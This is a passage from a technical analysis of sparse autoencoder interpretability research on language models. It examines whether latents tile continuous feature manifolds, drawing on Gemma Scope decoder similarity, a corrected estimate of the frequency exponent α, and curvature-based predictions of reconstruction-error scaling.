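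Some splitting did occur, but along a different variable. Three latents fired on roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, one at every line width, one mainly on long lines and one mainly near the end of the line. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports autoencoder latents with hill-shaped firing curves over line position in open models. Automatic labels often left out what these latents contributed to the counting, as expected if each label describes one tile.

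### Looking for crowded decoder vectors

Very fine tiling would produce nearly identical decoder vectors. Michaud and colleagues looked for such vectors in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The decoder vectors were closer together than random ones would be, but few were nearly identical. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour.

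In the one autoencoder that Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, which had about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of every such latent was dead: it did not fire on any of the more than 250 million tokens tested. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a manifold of characters and then shut off one latent in each pair to lower its L0. They found no sign that it was using these pairs to tile any manifold.

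By contrast, a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 latents in an autoencoder for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had a very close neighbour. Images may contain more continuous features than text does, but the sparsity penalty also differed. The Inception-v1 autoencoder had an L1 penalty, which is no larger when two identical latents share an activation than when one latent carries all of it. Gemma Scope penalises the number of active latents, so an active duplicate increases the penalty. The difference in penalty alone could therefore explain the contrast.

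The search also finds only tilings fine enough to give neighbouring latents a cosine above 0.97. On a circle, that takes about 26 tiles, and with ten tiles the cosine between neighbours is only 0.81. On a sphere in seven dimensions, even 10,000 decoder vectors have a typical nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.96 if they are placed at random, and at most about 0.88 if they are spaced as widely as possible. An autoencoder could therefore use 10,000 latents to tile such a sphere without producing many neighbours above 0.97. The Gemma result is good evidence against very fine tiling of curves, but weak evidence against tiling of higher-dimensional features, which matters most for scaling.

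### An estimate of α with the wrong sign

In the allocation model, tiling becomes pathological when $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. Here $\alpha$ describes how steeply feature frequencies fall, and $\beta$ describes how quickly extra latents help with one manifold. Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ by sorting the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often they fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell as the rank to the power −0.74 in the autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in the one with about 32,000. They write that this would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

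That does not follow from their own definition, in which frequency is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, so the two measurements give

$$\alpha = 0.74 - 1 = -0.26 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha = 0.57 - 1 = -0.43$$

A negative $\alpha$ is below every positive $\beta$, so the corrected estimate reverses the conclusion. The paper also offers a second estimate, which it calls highly speculative. If features are the units that networks acquire as they grow, the exponents of language models' scaling laws suggest an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34. The table compares these estimates with the measured slope $\beta$ for hollow spheres and the $\beta$ that geometry suggests for fine tilings in seven dimensions.

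| Basis for $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | If $\beta = 0.05$ | If $\beta = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, as published | 0.5 to 0.7 | Pathological | Pathological |
| Gemma Scope, corrected | −0.43 to −0.26 | Benign | Benign |
| Scaling laws of language models | 0.07 to 0.34 | Pathological | Benign or borderline |

The corrected figure is also unreliable, because it is measured on latents rather than features. Tiling flattens the curve by dividing a frequent feature among many latents that each fire rarely. In the allocation model with $\beta = 0.05$, if one feature is 100 times as common as another, each of its latents fires only about 1.25 times as often as each of the other's. The true feature frequencies could therefore fall more steeply than the measured latent frequencies.

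The same effect can be used to check whether most latents are tiles. If they were, the measured curve should be nearly flat, but its slope is −0.57. Real text complicates this because it covers a manifold unevenly (recent years come up far more often than distant ones), which would make the curve steeper again. On balance, the frequencies are mild evidence against the pathological regime, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

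### Why real autoencoders tile when the toys did not

The autoencoders for Llama and Claude show signs of tiling, although the toy autoencoders stopped adding useful latents once the radius varied. The encoder may explain some of this difference. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, whereas three of the five designs used on Llama select latents by rank, which may allow tiling at any radius. Selection by rank can't be the full explanation, because the L1 autoencoders for Llama also had a separate region for each day.

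Radii may also vary less in real models than in the toy data, where they ranged from 0.5 to 2. Take a ReLU latent with an encoder vector of length 1, and choose its threshold so that it fires within a given angle of its direction at radius 1. A 10% change in radius then has these effects:

| Fires within, at radius 1 | Fires within, at radius 0.9 | Rise in peak activation at radius 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
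| 90° | 90° | 10% |
| 67.5° | 65° | 16% |
| 45° | 38° | 34% |
| 22.5° | Nowhere | 131% |

A perfect tile's activation would rise by 10%. Wide tiles come close to this, while narrow ones are far off, so a varying radius limits how fine a tiling can be but still allows a coarse one. This would explain why real autoencoders seem to use a few broad, overlapping tiles. Repeating the toy experiment with several ranges of radius could test this explanation.

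Nobody has reported how much the radius varies along the Llama manifolds. The manifolds for days, years, colours and temperature each came from a single sentence template, which probably holds the intensity nearly constant. That could make the firing curves look cleaner than they would on ordinary text, but it can't explain why the latents tile, since the autoencoders learned them from ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues interpret distance from the origin in Claude as the model's confidence in its count, so the radius there presumably varies somewhat.

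Michaud and colleagues measured how many latents lower the loss, while Bhalla and colleagues measured where latents fire and how many are needed to reconstruct the activations. These measures can give conflicting results. In the four-latent solution for a circle, each latent fires on only half of the circle, so some localisation is normal even when a few latents capture the whole manifold. A direct comparison would count the latents that respond to one manifold in autoencoders of increasing width, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line position.

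The last difference is that the line-position curve bends through more dimensions than it has intrinsically. It has one intrinsic dimension but twists through six dimensions, whereas the toy spheres had almost as many intrinsic dimensions as the flat subspaces containing them. A code with few active latents may be unable to use a coordinate system for every dimension a manifold bends through, in which case it has to tile the manifold instead.

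### Curvature and the value of extra latents

*The Geometric Wall* includes a planted test of bending. The researchers built 150 manifolds in 128 dimensions, each from a flat piece and a set of random waves:

$$x(z) = Uz + \frac{a}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \cos(w_j \cdot z + \phi_j)$$

The point $z$ is drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional cube, and $U$ maps it into the larger space without changing its length. The $m = 256$ waves have random directions $v_j$, frequencies $w_j$ and phases $\phi_j$, and $a$ controls how strongly they bend the manifold. The intrinsic dimension $d$ ranged from 4 to 16 independently of $a$, and 13 manifolds were exactly flat. For each manifold, the researchers trained TopK autoencoders with $k = 32$ at five widths from 256 to 4,096.

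The autoencoders reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. Coordinate axes are enough for these, since 32 latents provide two for each of up to 16 dimensions. On the bent manifolds, the error kept falling as the number of latents grew far beyond two per intrinsic dimension, even though the distance from the centre varied. A varying radius therefore doesn't always cause the plateau seen in the sphere experiments. But these autoencoders used TopK, so the test doesn't show whether bending alone would have removed the plateau for a ReLU autoencoder.

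For the bent manifolds with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, the researchers measured how well dimension and curvature predicted two outcomes. The entries are shares of variance explained:

| Predictor | How fast error falls with width | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Strength of bending | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The first column agrees with the geometry of tiling, in which extra latents reduce the distance between neighbours more slowly when the intrinsic dimension is higher.

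The main study applied the same idea to 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, the researchers estimated how fast reconstruction error falls with width at an L0 of 50, and compared this rate with four measures of the shape of the layer's activations. Curvature was the best single predictor of the rate. When they left out one layer at a time, it explained 98% of the variance between layers in the smaller model and 87% in the larger. A formula fitted to either model predicted the rates in the other with an $R^2$ of at least 0.92.

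Shape and rate both change gradually with depth, so they might match only because each follows the layer number. To test this, the researchers predicted the rate in each block of neighbouring layers from the other layers, leaving out those next to the block. The best formula based on depth alone had an $R^2$ of −0.29 in the smaller model and 0.18 in the larger, while dimension and curvature together reached 0.83 and 0.96. The geometric measures therefore contain information that the layer number does not.

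It is less clear what curvature predicts, because most layers have autoencoders of only two widths. Two widths aren't enough to distinguish a slow decline in error from a fast decline towards a floor, the error that remains however wide the autoencoder is. Three layers of the smaller model have autoencoders of more widths. Across those layers, the apparent exponent fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature increased, but it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 in fits that allowed for a floor. So higher curvature in Gemma seems to go with a higher floor rather than a slower decline, as in the planted test. The floors are uncertain, because they come from six layers across the two models and the widest autoencoders had only about a quarter of the training they probably needed.

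The researchers also argue that curvature leaves an error that even infinitely many latents could not remove, because any sparse combination lies in a flat subspace. This can't be right for a single manifold, because a dictionary with a latent along every ray would reconstruct each point with one latent, as Gao and colleagues' point about infinite width implies. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers make the more defensible claim that extra width reduces the error only slowly within the range of trainable widths.

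These measurements don't show that individual features are curved, because they describe all of a layer's activations together rather than a single feature such as temperature. The curvature measure compares the 30 nearest neighbours of each activation with the 200 nearest, to see how much more of the variance falls outside the leading directions in the larger group. Ordinary one-dimensional features could produce the same increase, because a larger neighbourhood includes activations with different features switched on, and each new feature adds a direction. One could test this by running the measure on SynthSAEBench-16k, where every planted feature is a straight line.
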